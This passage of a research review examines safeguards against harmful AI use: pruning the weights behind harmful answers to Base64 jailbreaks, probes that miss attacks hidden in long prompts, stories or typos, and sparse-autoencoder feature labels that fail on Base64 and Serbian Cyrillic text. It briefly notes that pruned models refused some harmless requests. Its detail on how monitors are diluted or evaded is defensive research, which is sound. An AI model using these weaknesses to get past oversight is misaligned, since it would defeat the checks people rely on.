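To choose the weights, the researchers collected harmful answers from a version of the model that no longer refused. For each weight W, they computed

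score = W × (change in loss per unit change in W)

where the loss is high when the model finds the harmful answer unlikely. If W is 0.5 and the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit that W rises, the score is −0.1. Setting that weight to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1, so the harmful answer would become less likely. They removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for a set of ordinary tasks. This came to between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the model, or roughly 70,000 to 140,000 weights out of 14 billion.

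They then gave the original and pruned models 150 harmful requests in Base64. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means a specific and useful harmful answer.

| Model | Average score: original | Average score: pruned | Answers above 0.3: original | Answers above 0.3: pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.139 | 0.016 | 20.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.112 | 0.027 | 17.8% | 3.1% |

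The researchers left Llama-3.1-8B out because it couldn't decode Base64. They had chosen the weights using harmful requests in ordinary English, so the result suggests that the models use some of the same weights to write a harmful answer whether or not the request is encoded. A safeguard that acts on these weights might not need to recognise the encoding.

The pruned models may instead have started refusing Base64 in general, or lost some of their ability to read it. They did become more cautious, and refused some harmless requests, such as ordinary questions about money. The Base64 test used only harmful requests, and the tests of general ability didn't include Base64, so neither rules out these explanations. Measuring the harm gap on Base64 before and after pruning would help to settle this.

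The researchers tried to find out, using plain text, whether the pruned models were refusing harmful requests or were unable to answer them. When they also removed the models' ability to refuse, the pruned models mostly replied to harmful requests with incoherent text. So pruning does more than make the models more cautious, at least in English.

Pruning also reduced harmful answers to translated requests in all nine languages tested. The average score across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese fell from 0.107 to 0.007 in Llama and from 0.081 to 0.026 in the larger Qwen model. The weakest result was in Swahili, where the larger Qwen model's score fell only from 0.131 to 0.049. When the researchers combined the translations with a well-known English role-playing trick, pruning cut the scores by more than 99%, but this is weaker evidence about language because part of each prompt was in English.

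Pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous. This suggests that a probe for harmful intent could still work on a pruned model, though this would need testing. A small amount of training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so pruning would give limited protection to a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

### Probes on long, rewritten and misspelt text

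Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) show in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes often fail even on ordinary English, so a model's understanding of a text is not enough for detection. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts with an attack buried in a very large amount of code. They also had another Gemini model rewrite short attacks as stories. The table gives the share of attacks each method missed.

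| Method | Short attacks | Attacks in long prompts | Attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Probe that takes the highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

Long prompts are a problem mostly because averaging scores over many harmless tokens dilutes the score of an attack. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that each score 10, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.1, just on the harmful side of zero. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, it is about −0.99. An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight, but a million small weights can still outweigh a few large ones. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest,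 so the length of the rest of the prompt matters much less.

Stories are a more serious problem for the idea that a probe detects whatever the model understands. The researchers kept only rewritten attacks that drew a harmful answer from the model, as judged by an automatic rater, so the model had understood the requests well enough to help. The preferred probe still missed 42.5% of them. Some of these misses came from the threshold, which the researchers set so that false alarms on everyday prompts would be very rare. But with the same threshold, the probe missed only 8.6% of the short attacks. A probe seems to detect an attack only if the model understands it, but the model's understanding clearly doesn't guarantee detection.

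Kramár and colleagues got better results by combining a probe with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases, and the language model handles the uncertain ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. However, if the text is in a private cipher, a language model that is given only the text would also have to be able to decode it.

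Even small changes to the text can weaken these safeguards. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested probes that detect malicious prompts, including prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions. They added about three ordinary typing errors to each message, such as a wrong letter or a missing full stop. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, a probe that reads only the last token caught 85.4% of malicious prompts, down from 97.4%.

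The AUC fell by only about half a point, from 0.998 to 0.9925. This makes the lack of a detection rate in He and colleagues' cipher experiment more important, because their probe lost between one and three points of AUC compared with plain text. The two studies used different probes and data, so the cipher probe's loss in detection can't be calculated from the other study's results, but it could be substantial.

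David and colleagues found that a typo turns the direction of the activation where it occurs by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect is below 15% of its original size about ten tokens later. They therefore added about 30 tokens of fixed text after each message, retrained the probe to read the activation at the end of that text, and removed the text before the model replied. The loss from typos fell from 12 points to 0.6.

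Probes that read many tokens also worked well when the errors were near the end of the message. They did worse when errors were spread throughout the text. The researchers put a typo in every second word, which makes text a little like a cipher that a model can mostly read. Detection fell by 3.8 points for an attention probe and by 16.8 points for one that averaged over the whole message.

The typos that weakened detection also made the models' own refusals less reliable, though the numbers are small. Another model compared 294 pairs of replies from three models to malicious prompts with and without typos, covering both kinds of typing error. In 15 pairs, the model being tested refused the clean prompt but complied with the misspelt one, mostly when every second word had a typo.

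Changing the source of the prompts reduced the probes' performance more than typos did. David and colleagues drew their training data from 29 public collections. When they left each collection out of training in turn and tested on it, AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe, with no typos added. High scores on data that resembles the training set are therefore a poor guide to how well a probe will detect an unfamiliar kind of attack, encoded or not.

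Changes of language seem to do less harm, at least on average. He and colleagues trained one version of their probe only on English conversations and another on the same number of conversations in a mixture of languages. On non-English text, the English-only version had an AUC of 0.9966 and the mixed version 0.9974. These scores may be high partly because the test was easy, since the conversations came from the collection that contrasts biological attacks with everyday chats. They also report only one figure per version for all non-English text. If only a few of the conversations were in Amharic or Yoruba, the probe could have failed on every one of them with little effect on that figure.

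## The Base64 feature that needed decoding before anyone could read it

A probe detects only what researchers train it to detect, such as requests for help with weapons. A sparse autoencoder can also find patterns nobody thought to look for, but someone then has to work out what each one means. Bricken and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023 with a feature that responded to only some Base64 strings. They knew how to decode Base64 but didn't think to do so until they came across a clue by chance.

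### One feature becomes three

"Towards Monosemanticity" studied a language model with one layer and 512 neurons, and trained dictionaries of several sizes on its activations. In the smallest dictionary, with 512 features, a single feature was active on every token of a Base64 string. This feature also made the model more likely to continue with fragments such as "Qg" and "zA", which look like more Base64.

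In the dictionary with 4,096 features, three features covered Base64 text, and in one with 16,384 there were many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. A larger dictionary can give separate features to related patterns that a small one has to cover with a single general feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the next size up had two, and the largest had eleven.

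Two of the three Base64 features were fairly easy to understand. One (A/1/2357) responded mostly to letters and the other (A/1/2364) mostly to digits. The two predicted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gave digits much lower scores.

This difference comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits, so it would cut "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp". If "8" appears as a token by itself, the next character can't be a digit. Without this clue, the model would have to give a digit about a 16% chance of coming next in random Base64, because 10 of the 64 characters are digits. A separate feature for single digits therefore lets the model predict the next character slightly better, even when the string is random.

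The remaining feature, A/1/1544, was active on some Base64 strings and not on others, with no obvious rule.

### Six spaces

The clue was a token that A/1/1544 responded to especially strongly, `ICAgICAg`. To decode its first four characters by hand, look up their numbers in the Base64 alphabet. I is 8, C is 2, A is 0 and g is 32. In binary, with six digits each, these are

`001000 000010 000000 100000`

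Cutting the same 24 digits into groups of eight gives

`00100000 00100000 00100000`

Each group is the number 32, which is how computers store a space. The other four characters repeat the first four, so `ICAgICAg` decodes to six spaces.

Long runs of spaces are rare in prose but common in computer code, where programmers use them to indent lines. The Base64 encoding of "cat" changes with the word's position in the text, but a run of five or more spaces always produces `ICAg` because every character in the run is the same. A person who had seen a lot of Base64-encoded code might well recognise it.

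Joshua Batson, one of the researchers, described in a thread posted as thebasepoint (2023) how his colleague Brian Chen noticed that the feature responded strongly to `ICAg` and then decoded the feature's other examples. According to Batson, all of them were readable text, usually pieces of code. The new hypothesis was that A/1/1544 responds to Base64 that encodes ASCII, the basic set of characters used for English text and most code.

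Base64 decodes properly only in groups of four characters, and an example may start in the middle of a group, so the researchers picked the stretch of each example that decoded to the most readable characters. The strongest examples for A/1/1544 contained stretches that decoded to ASCII text, but none of the strongest examples for the letter and digit features did.

The comparison with the other two features matters because a search for the most readable stretch will find something even in random data. About 37% of random bytes are printable characters, so four Base64 characters decode to three printable characters about 5% of the time. For 16 Base64 characters, the chance of fully printable text is about 1 in 150,000. Short readable fragments alone would therefore be weak evidence, but the same search found no text in the examples for the other two features.

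However, the check covered only the strongest examples. Bricken and colleagues warn that a neuron can seem to have one meaning in its strongest examples and several in its weaker ones. A more demanding test would encode a few thousand English paragraphs and a few thousand random strings of the same length, and measure how often the feature responds to each.

The result also doesn't show that the model can read the encoded text. Every ASCII character is stored as a byte whose first bit is 0. The first character of each group of four in Base64 must therefore be a capital letter or one of the letters a to f, which is half of the 64 characters Base64 uses. A model could learn to spot this pattern without decoding anything, and a one-layer model presumably does something like this. The usual encoding of Amharic uses bytes whose first bit is 1, so a feature of this kind would probably miss Amharic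 text in Base64.

### Forming a hypothesis, testing it and judging the feature

Once someone had suggested that the strings contained text, even a person who knew nothing about Base64 could check by pasting the examples into a standard decoder and seeing code come out. The decoder had been available all along, but it didn't help until someone thought to use it on this feature.

The researchers could also have got the idea by routinely running an automatic decoder on every Base64 example. But that works only for properties someone has thought to check. A feature might instead separate strings that encode pictures from those that encode compressed files, or old certificates from new ones, and each of these needs its own check. Programmers can list many such possibilities for Base64, but a team with no Amharic speaker would struggle to do the same for Amharic.

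Templeton and colleagues had all the knowledge they needed to interpret one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active on a Python program in which someone had misspelt the variable "right" as "rihgt". It also responded to similar mistakes in two other programming languages, so it wasn't specific to Python. It was inactive on misspelt English prose, which ruled out a general detector of typing errors. Because it also responded to other faults in code, such as dividing by zero, they concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code. Each test took only a few lines of text, but someone who couldn't program would not have known which lines to write.

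Judging whether a feature matters takes different knowledge again, including whether the model uses it. Bricken and colleagues could test this by switching a feature off and seeing which predictions got worse. Strong activity isn't a reliable sign of importance. When Claude 3 Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was only the 70th most active but had one of the five largest effects on the answer.

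A reviewer also has to decide whether the feature is relevant to safety. Knowing that a string contains text could help someone looking for hidden messages, but A/1/1544 doesn't show whether the text is a web page or malicious software. Somebody has to decode the string and understand the result, and for some subjects only a specialist could do that.

Decoding a Base64 string brings it into R, the set of inputs that reviewers can read. A feature can still be unreadable after its example strings are decoded, because understanding it depends on comparing many of them. Before Chen's discovery, every example of A/1/1544 was easy to decode, but the feature was still unexplained.

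### More features than people can read

The one-layer model was small enough for its researchers to investigate odd cases. Even so, one person did all the manual scoring. He covered 162 features and neurons and rated 412 ranges of their activity, from weak to strong.

The scoring instructions have the scorer first form an interpretation of the feature and then rate that interpretation, for example by how well it fits the most active tokens and the feature's effect on the next token. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the scorer could not suggest any meaning, so it doesn't show whether the pattern has no meaning or has one the scorer doesn't know about.

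A vague interpretation could also score well. If the scorer had labelled A/1/1544 simply "Base64", the label would fit both the feature's strong examples, which are all Base64, and its prediction of more Base64. It might lose a point or two for being unspecific. The label's main fault is that the feature stays inactive on a great deal of other Base64, which the instructions don't cover. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had similar difficulty measuring how reliably a feature responds to everything its label describes, and they suspect that many features are more specific than their displayed examples suggest.

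Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which some 65% were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Interpreting the remaining 12 million or so at five minutes each would take one person a million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work. Some features would take much longer, probably including those that depend on unusual knowledge.

Smaller dictionaries would take less work to review, but they leave out rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that in a dictionary with N active features, a concept has about an even chance of getting its own feature if it appears roughly once in every N tokens of the training text. By that estimate, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active features to have that chance. The most obscure concepts, which few people can recognise, would therefore tend to appear only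 in the largest dictionaries, which are the hardest to review.

Some features may be hard to interpret even when the dictionary describes the model correctly. In a one-layer model, a feature with strength a adds a fixed multiple of a to the score of each possible next token. Because probabilities are proportional to e raised to the score, the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is

P(token 2) / P(token 1) = k · e^(a·(w₂ − w₁))

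where w₁ and w₂ are the feature's fixed weights for the two tokens, and k depends on everything else in the model. If w₂ is larger than w₁, the ratio always rises as the feature gets stronger. If it is smaller, the ratio always falls.

Many ordinary concepts don't behave like this. Suppose a model is predicting whether a person in a story is at the "office" or at "home" on a weekday. From childhood to middle age, "office" becomes more likely relative to "home", and after retirement it becomes less likely again. A single feature that grew with age couldn't produce this rise and fall, so the model would need to combine at least two. A reviewer who looked at any one of them alone might find no clear concept in it, because it is there to help fit a curve.

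This restriction applies strictly only to features that act directly on the output. In a larger model, the later layers can produce more complicated effects. It isn't known how many real features are hard to read for this reason, but Bricken and colleagues did find features shaped by the model's own arithmetic. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. They suspect this is partly because a single feature for "the" in physics can make sharper predictions than adding the scores for "the" and for physics.

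Published examples give little idea of how often researchers fail to explain a feature. Batson says "countless" features looked like bugs at first, but nearly all of them turned out to reflect real properties of the model. This is encouraging, but the model had only one layer and the team could spend a long time on it. If nobody had noticed the six spaces, researchers might have mistaken A/1/1544 for noise.

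### Ways to manage without an expert

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked Trenton Bricken whether the Base64 story meant that smarter models would be harder to interpret, since it had taken a person with "esoteric knowledge" to explain the feature. Bricken first suggested watching for features that had never been active before, because their activation would be a warning sign even if nobody knew what they meant.

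But large dictionaries contain many rare features. A million features that were each active once in 100 million tokens would together produce an event about every 100 tokens. At first, nearly all of these events would be new. An alarm would need another way to choose among them, which again raises the question of what the features mean.

Bricken also pointed out that reviewers can often use the coarser feature. To catch messages hidden in Base64, they need only the single feature from the 512-item dictionary to flag the text, which software can then decode. The finer distinctions matter less once someone can read the contents. This works for Base64 but wouldn't help with a private code that no software can decode.

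Coarse features could also guide a search for finer ones. In Bricken's example, researchers looking for an anthrax feature could first find a general biology feature in a small dictionary that takes little compute to train, then train a larger one only on text that activates something in that direction. They would explore one branch in detail and ignore the rest. Patel doubted that a model's features would follow categories that make sense to people, and another guest, Sholto Douglas, suggested that the anthrax feature might turn up in an unrelated branch. Bricken thought this unlikely but agreed that it needed testing.

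Two months later, Templeton and colleagues published evidence that partly supports him. Features with similar directions usually had related meanings. For example, they found groups of features for particular diseases, vaccines and organs near a feature for immunology. But the two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, with no counterpart near that feature in the smallest dictionary. A search that started from the smallest dictionary could have missed them.

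Researchers can also interpret a feature by its effect on the output, and they explained the digit feature this way. Its examples showed that it responded to digits, and its predictions showed why that was useful. For A/1/1544, though, the helpful clue came from the input.

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the features of open models, lists a feature in a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, that a language model labelled "base64 encoding". The tokens it promotes most include "Sixty", "6", "encoder" and "encoded". These look like words for talking about Base64, whereas the feature in the one-layer model promoted fragments of Base64 itself. Although the label alone doesn't show it, the Gemma feature may therefore respond at least partly to discussions of encoding, which would make it unreliable for detecting encoded messages.

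Another feature on Neuronpedia, from Llama 3.1 8B, has a more detailed automatic label, which describes long runs of Base64-style characters such as those in the text files that store cryptographic keys. The tokens it promotes include "htmlentities", "CreateMap" and "freezes", which have no obvious connection and so do little to explain the feature. The label is about as specific as "Base64" was for the one-layer model. Keys decode to what looks like random data, so if the feature responds more strongly to them than to other Base64, it is close to the opposite of A/1/1544. Decoding its examples and comparing them with Base64 strings that leave it inactive could show whether it does.

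Language models could take over some of this work, and they can sometimes already draw on information that the human labeller lacks. Bricken described a feature that a human had labelled as responding to Latin words. A model gave it the narrower label of Latin words that define plants. A current model that can read Base64 might also spot the six spaces quickly, so this puzzle may no longer need a human with Chen's experience.

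But a labelling model also needs the right comparisons. If it is given the active examples alongside random web pages, "Base64" will seem to explain everything, because those pages contain so little Base64. To find a better label, it needs Base64 strings that don't activate the feature. Bricken suggested that a model could look for such cases itself by editing a text, predicting whether the feature would respond and then checking. For A/1/1544, it could encode a paragraph of English, replace the result with random characters of the same length, and detect the fall in activity. It would still have to generate that particular change, but it could also try thousands of others, more cheaply than any team of human reviewers could.

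## Automatic feature labels tested on Serbian in two scripts

Researchers have studied few features as closely as Bricken and colleagues studied their Base64 feature. For most features, a reviewer sees only a short label, such as "political leaders", written by a language model that has read a few dozen examples. A reviewer who wants to know when a model is processing violent content might search Neuronpedia for features labelled "violent content" and watch for when they activate. This works only if those features respond to violent content in every language and script the model can read, which the reviewer can't tell from the label.

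### How a model writes and scores labels

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source labelling method that later studies have reused. The researchers ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. They then gave 40 short extracts for each feature, with the active tokens marked, to a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, and asked it to describe what the extracts had in common. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

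The last step is to score the label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other extracts. In a test called detection, a model reads the label and an extract and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In another, called fuzzing, some words in the extract are marked, and the model judges whether those words activate the feature. Each test costs roughly $600 to $700 per 100,000 features, so checking a label costs about 30 times as much as writing it.

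Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on a feature's strongest examples were concise and specific but missed many of its weaker examples. Labels based on examples of every strength covered more cases but were sometimes too vague to be useful.

Both steps favour common languages. The labelling model can describe only what is in the sample, which came from a web collection called RedPajama-v2. In one widely used portion of that collection, 74% of the documents are in English and the rest are in German, French, Spanish or Italian. If a feature responds to floods in English and Serbian, the sample will probably contain only English examples of it. The labelling model may still write "floods", a label that seems to cover every language.

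The score is unlikely to reveal that a feature labelled "floods" fails to respond to floods in Serbian. The scoring model is tested on texts where the feature was active and texts where it was inactive. The Serbian texts that the feature missed could appear only in the inactive group, which is usually a random sample. About 0.25% of web pages are in Serbian, so 100 random pages would include a Serbian one about a quarter of the time, and it would rarely be about floods. The label could therefore get an excellent score even if the feature never responded to Serbian.

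### One language in two scripts

To find such failures, a researcher needs texts with the same meaning in different forms. Translation changes the words and grammar as well as the script, so it can't show which change made a feature stop responding. Karne (2026) avoided this problem in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* by using Serbian, which its speakers write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. For example, the word for "border" is "granica" in Latin script and "граница" in Cyrillic.

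Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, drawing about equally on news, educational texts and travel guides. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian, and Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin script. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a paraphrase of each, and native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected them where necessary. Karne also paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length in the same language and script. This made 3,600 texts.

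The main model was Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. Google has published sparse autoencoders for it, and Karne used versions with 16,384 features per layer. Karne recorded which features were active at the last token of each text. At layer 31, about 22 features were active on average.

Before testing the labels, Karne measured how many features different versions of a sentence had in common. The measure was the overlap that Anthropic calculated for Claude 3.5 Haiku (features active in both texts as a share of those active in either), averaged here over all layers:

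| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | Script | 0.73 |
| English original and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | Language | 0.50 |
| English original and Russian paraphrase | Script, wording and language | 0.39 |
| English original and unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and meaning | 0.13 |

If two texts each have 22 active features, an overlap of 0.39 means that they share about 12, and 0.13 means about five. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase therefore share many more features than two unrelated sentences do. This agrees with earlier evidence that models represent different languages partly through shared concepts. Changing only the script had the smallest effect, although the overlap between the two Serbian versions fell sharply near the end of the model.

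### Testing the labels

Karne then looked for features that seemed to represent meaning. A feature counted for a sentence if it was active for both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, which differ in script, language and wording. Its label on Neuronpedia also had to describe a subject, such as "tourism", rather than a form, such as "Cyrillic characters". Claude Sonnet wrote the labels for the main analysis, and another Claude model sorted them. At layer 53, this left 555 features and 1,392 feature-sentence pairs.

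For each pair, Karne checked whether the feature was also active on other versions of the same sentence:

miss rate = pairs where the feature is inactive on the new version / all pairs

If a feature labelled "tourism" responds to a sentence about castles in English and Russian but not in Serbian Cyrillic, that counts as one miss for Serbian Cyrillic. Neuronpedia had labels for four layers:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
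|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed about one in 14 English paraphrases, one in four Serbian sentences in Latin script and one in three in Cyrillic. For example, a feature labelled "political leaders" was active on a sentence about the Chinese leader Hu Jintao in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Another feature, labelled "diseases and conditions", missed a sentence about infectious diseases only in its Serbian Latin version.

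The comparison between English and Serbian is somewhat unfair because Karne chose features that were already active on the English original, so they were likely to be active on an English paraphrase too. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, since neither script was used to select the features. At layer 16, the two scripts had almost the same miss rate. At layer 53, the miss rate for Cyrillic was 1.35 times the rate for Latin (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48).

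The same pattern appeared in two smaller models from the same family. In the last layer tested in each, the 12-billion-parameter model missed 27.9% of the Latin versions and 37.3% of the Cyrillic ones, and the 1-billion-parameter model missed 49.4% and 58.2%. The 1-billion-parameter model missed only 5.9% of English paraphrases, so its features were not unreliable in general.

Karne suggests that the features work best on the kinds of text the model saw most in training. English accounts for 40% to 45% of the pages in recent versions of Common Crawl, Russian for 6% to 7%, and Serbian for under 0.3%. By one estimate, about 70% of Serbian text is in Latin script. The miss rates at layer 53 rise as these shares fall, though Gemma's training mix could be different.

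Cyrillic also breaks into more tokens, about 2.3 per word, compared with 2.0 for Serbian Latin and 1.2 for English. Karne found that the difference in token counts accounted for only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the two Serbian versions. But that test used all active features, averaged over every layer, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect on the labelled features at layer 53.

### Shared meaning with a narrower range

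These features do respond to meaning. At layer 53, they were active on about 65% of the Serbian Cyrillic versions but only about 4% of unrelated Serbian Cyrillic sentences, which makes them about 16 times as likely to be active when the right content is present. They were still inactive on about a third of the Serbian Cyrillic versions.

A label such as "floods" can mean that the text is about floods whenever the feature is active, or that the feature is active whenever the text is about floods. Suppose a feature is active on 93 of 100 English texts about floods, 65 of 100 Serbian Cyrillic ones, and no other texts. The first claim is then true in both languages, but the second is much less true in Serbian. Someone who finds the feature active can trust the label in either language, but an inactive feature is weaker evidence in Serbian than in English that a text is not about floods. The second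 claim matters more for a safety monitor, which has to notice harmful content whenever it appears.

The features also vary in how closely they follow content. At layer 16, they were active on more than a fifth of unrelated sentences, so some of them must represent something quite general. This makes the early layers a weaker test of whether labels apply across languages, and may partly explain why the two scripts differ so little there.

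### What a miss can mean

Not every miss is a failure to detect the labelled concept, because the concept is sometimes absent from the sentence. Karne examined 60 misses by hand and judged that 92% of the labels at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, but that the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiations with prisoners, but not on the Serbian one. The label probably describes only part of what the feature responds to.

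The miss rates therefore don't measure the share of floods or diseases that a monitor would overlook. Multiplying 34.6% by 0.58 wouldn't give that share either, because nobody checked how often the labelled concept was present when the feature was active. Even the 58% is only a rough figure, because Karne did the checking alone and could see which script each feature had missed. It does show a second fault, separate from how well the features work in Serbian, which is that some labels are incomplete even in English.

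The miss rate barely depends on the content of the labels. Karne used them only to choose which features to include, and the results were similar without that step. When a second model, Gemini Flash Lite, wrote the labels, the ratio between the scripts was 1.36 instead of 1.35. This is good evidence that the difference lies in the features. A better labeler couldn't make a feature respond to Cyrillic, but could note in the label that it often doesn't.

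Reading only the last token probably raised the number of misses. A feature for borders might be active on the word "граница" mid-sentence but inactive by the end. Karne would count that as a miss, but a monitor that checked every token would detect it. At the last token, the late layers are also computing the next word in a particular language, so differences between languages are easiest to find there.

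When a feature is missed, its signal could also be weak rather than absent. These autoencoders set a feature to zero unless it passes a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 300 and a feature reaches 520 in English, 340 in Serbian Latin and 280 in Serbian Cyrillic. Karne's method would record it as active in the first two and inactive in Cyrillic, although the model still represents the concept there. This would resemble the lower harmfulness scores that Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages. Testing this explanation would require the strengths before the threshold, but Karne reports only whether each feature was active.

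Karne also raises the possibility that a more general feature becomes active when a specific one doesn't. The model might represent the Polish skier in one sentence with an "Olympic athletes" feature in English but only a "sports" feature in Serbian Cyrillic. A reviewer who watched for general features would then still notice the subject. The lost detail would matter more for a hazardous topic, because a reviewer couldn't use a general "biology" feature to tell a weapons request from homework.

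The study also covers only three languages, and Serbian and Russian are closely related. Features might do worse in Amharic or Burmese, which have less training text and no close relative among the largest languages. The sentences came from ordinary news, educational texts and travel guides, so it isn't known whether features for violence or deception lose as much.

### Labelling 540 features for $50

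Labels can also be too narrow. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) looked for features that respond mainly to one language. Using text in 15 languages, they found 540 among about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model. To qualify, a feature had to be active on more than 10% of the tokens and at least 98% of the examples in one language, and less than half as often in any other.

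GPT-4.1 wrote a label for each feature from its 40 strongest examples. Writing the labels cost about $5 and scoring them about $45, or around nine cents per feature in total. Median accuracy was 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, where guessing would give 0.5.

Accuracy combines two kinds of error. Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real, and recall is the share of real activations that the label predicts. Across both tests, the labels averaged 0.85 for precision and 0.64 for recall. The detection scores varied considerably by language:

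| Language | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Russian | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Japanese | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Korean | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| English | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

Each test used 50 examples where the feature was active and 50 where it wasn't. With the average Korean label, a scoring model would identify about 21 or 22 of the 50 active examples and wrongly pick one or two of the inactive ones.

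GPT-4.1 mislabeled a feature that was active on nearly every Korean text in the collection. The feature's strongest examples included a sentence about King Sejong, who introduced the Korean alphabet in the 15th century, and GPT-4.1 described it as marking names, numbers and terms related to him. A model using this label to predict the feature's activity found only 2 of the 50 active examples. The label "Korean text" would have done far better. A reviewer who saw this feature become active might think the model was processing medieval history, when the activity only indicated that the text was in Korean.

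Like Paulo and colleagues, Andrylie and colleagues attribute the low recall to labels based on the strongest examples, which may come from only one or a few languages. The fault was easy to see here because the scoring texts included plenty of Korean. A test with almost all its texts in English might have found too few active examples to score the label.

English labels had the lowest accuracy of the 15 languages, even though English made up about three-quarters of the autoencoders' training data, so these results don't support a simple rule that more training text in a language gives better labels. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that so much English text leads an autoencoder to learn many narrow English features, which their search for frequently active features would mostly miss. The English features they did find had broad roles, such as marking conversational or formal writing, and such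 descriptions make it hard to predict whether a particular English sentence will activate the feature. The 540 features are mainly about a language, so their scores don't show how well labels for subjects such as disease apply in Korean.

### Finding the missing condition

One possible fix is to have the labelling model test its own descriptions. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that does this. It starts with an ordinary label and writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It then runs them through the model being studied and revises the label to fit the results. This is close to what Trenton Bricken suggested for the Base64 feature.

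In one example, the first label described a feature as responding to expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. The tests showed that this label left out the main condition, that the text had to be in informal French. A reviewer relying on the first label would have expected the feature to respond to English questions about broken computers.

It is less clear how often such revisions help. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the system compared one original label with up to four revised ones, and if all five were equally good, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The Gemini and Claude results are therefore close to chance, and the GPT-4o mini result is below it. The French example is better evidence than these win rates because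 it shows a specific condition that the first label missed.

A system like this also has to choose the right test. It could discover the French condition because French appeared in the feature's examples, but an English list of examples for "political leaders" would give it no reason to try Serbian Cyrillic. More simply, Karne proposes drawing the examples from several languages and flagging features that respond inconsistently to versions of the same text. Neither change has been tested, but collections such as FLORES+ already provide the translations. The cost of scoring in the study by Andrylie and colleagues suggests that money would not be the main obstacle, at least for features already identified as important.

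### Encoded text

There seems to be no published test of automatic labels on encoded text. Karne's study didn't include any, and Karne describes earlier evaluations of labels as monolingual. The nearest evidence is the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, because converting one to the other replaces letters by a fixed rule, much like a simple cipher. But Gemma was presumably trained on a good deal of Serbian in both scripts and on far less text in most ciphers. If unfamiliarity explains the misses, encoded text should produce more of them. Verma and colleagues found low similarity between English sentences and their encoded versions, which also suggests that labels would miss more on encoded text.

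However, the probe that He and colleagues trained on plain text worked well on five ciphers once the model had learned to read them. A probe can combine weak signals from across an activation, whereas a single feature registers only if it passes its threshold. Individual labelled features could therefore fail on a cipher even where a probe succeeds.

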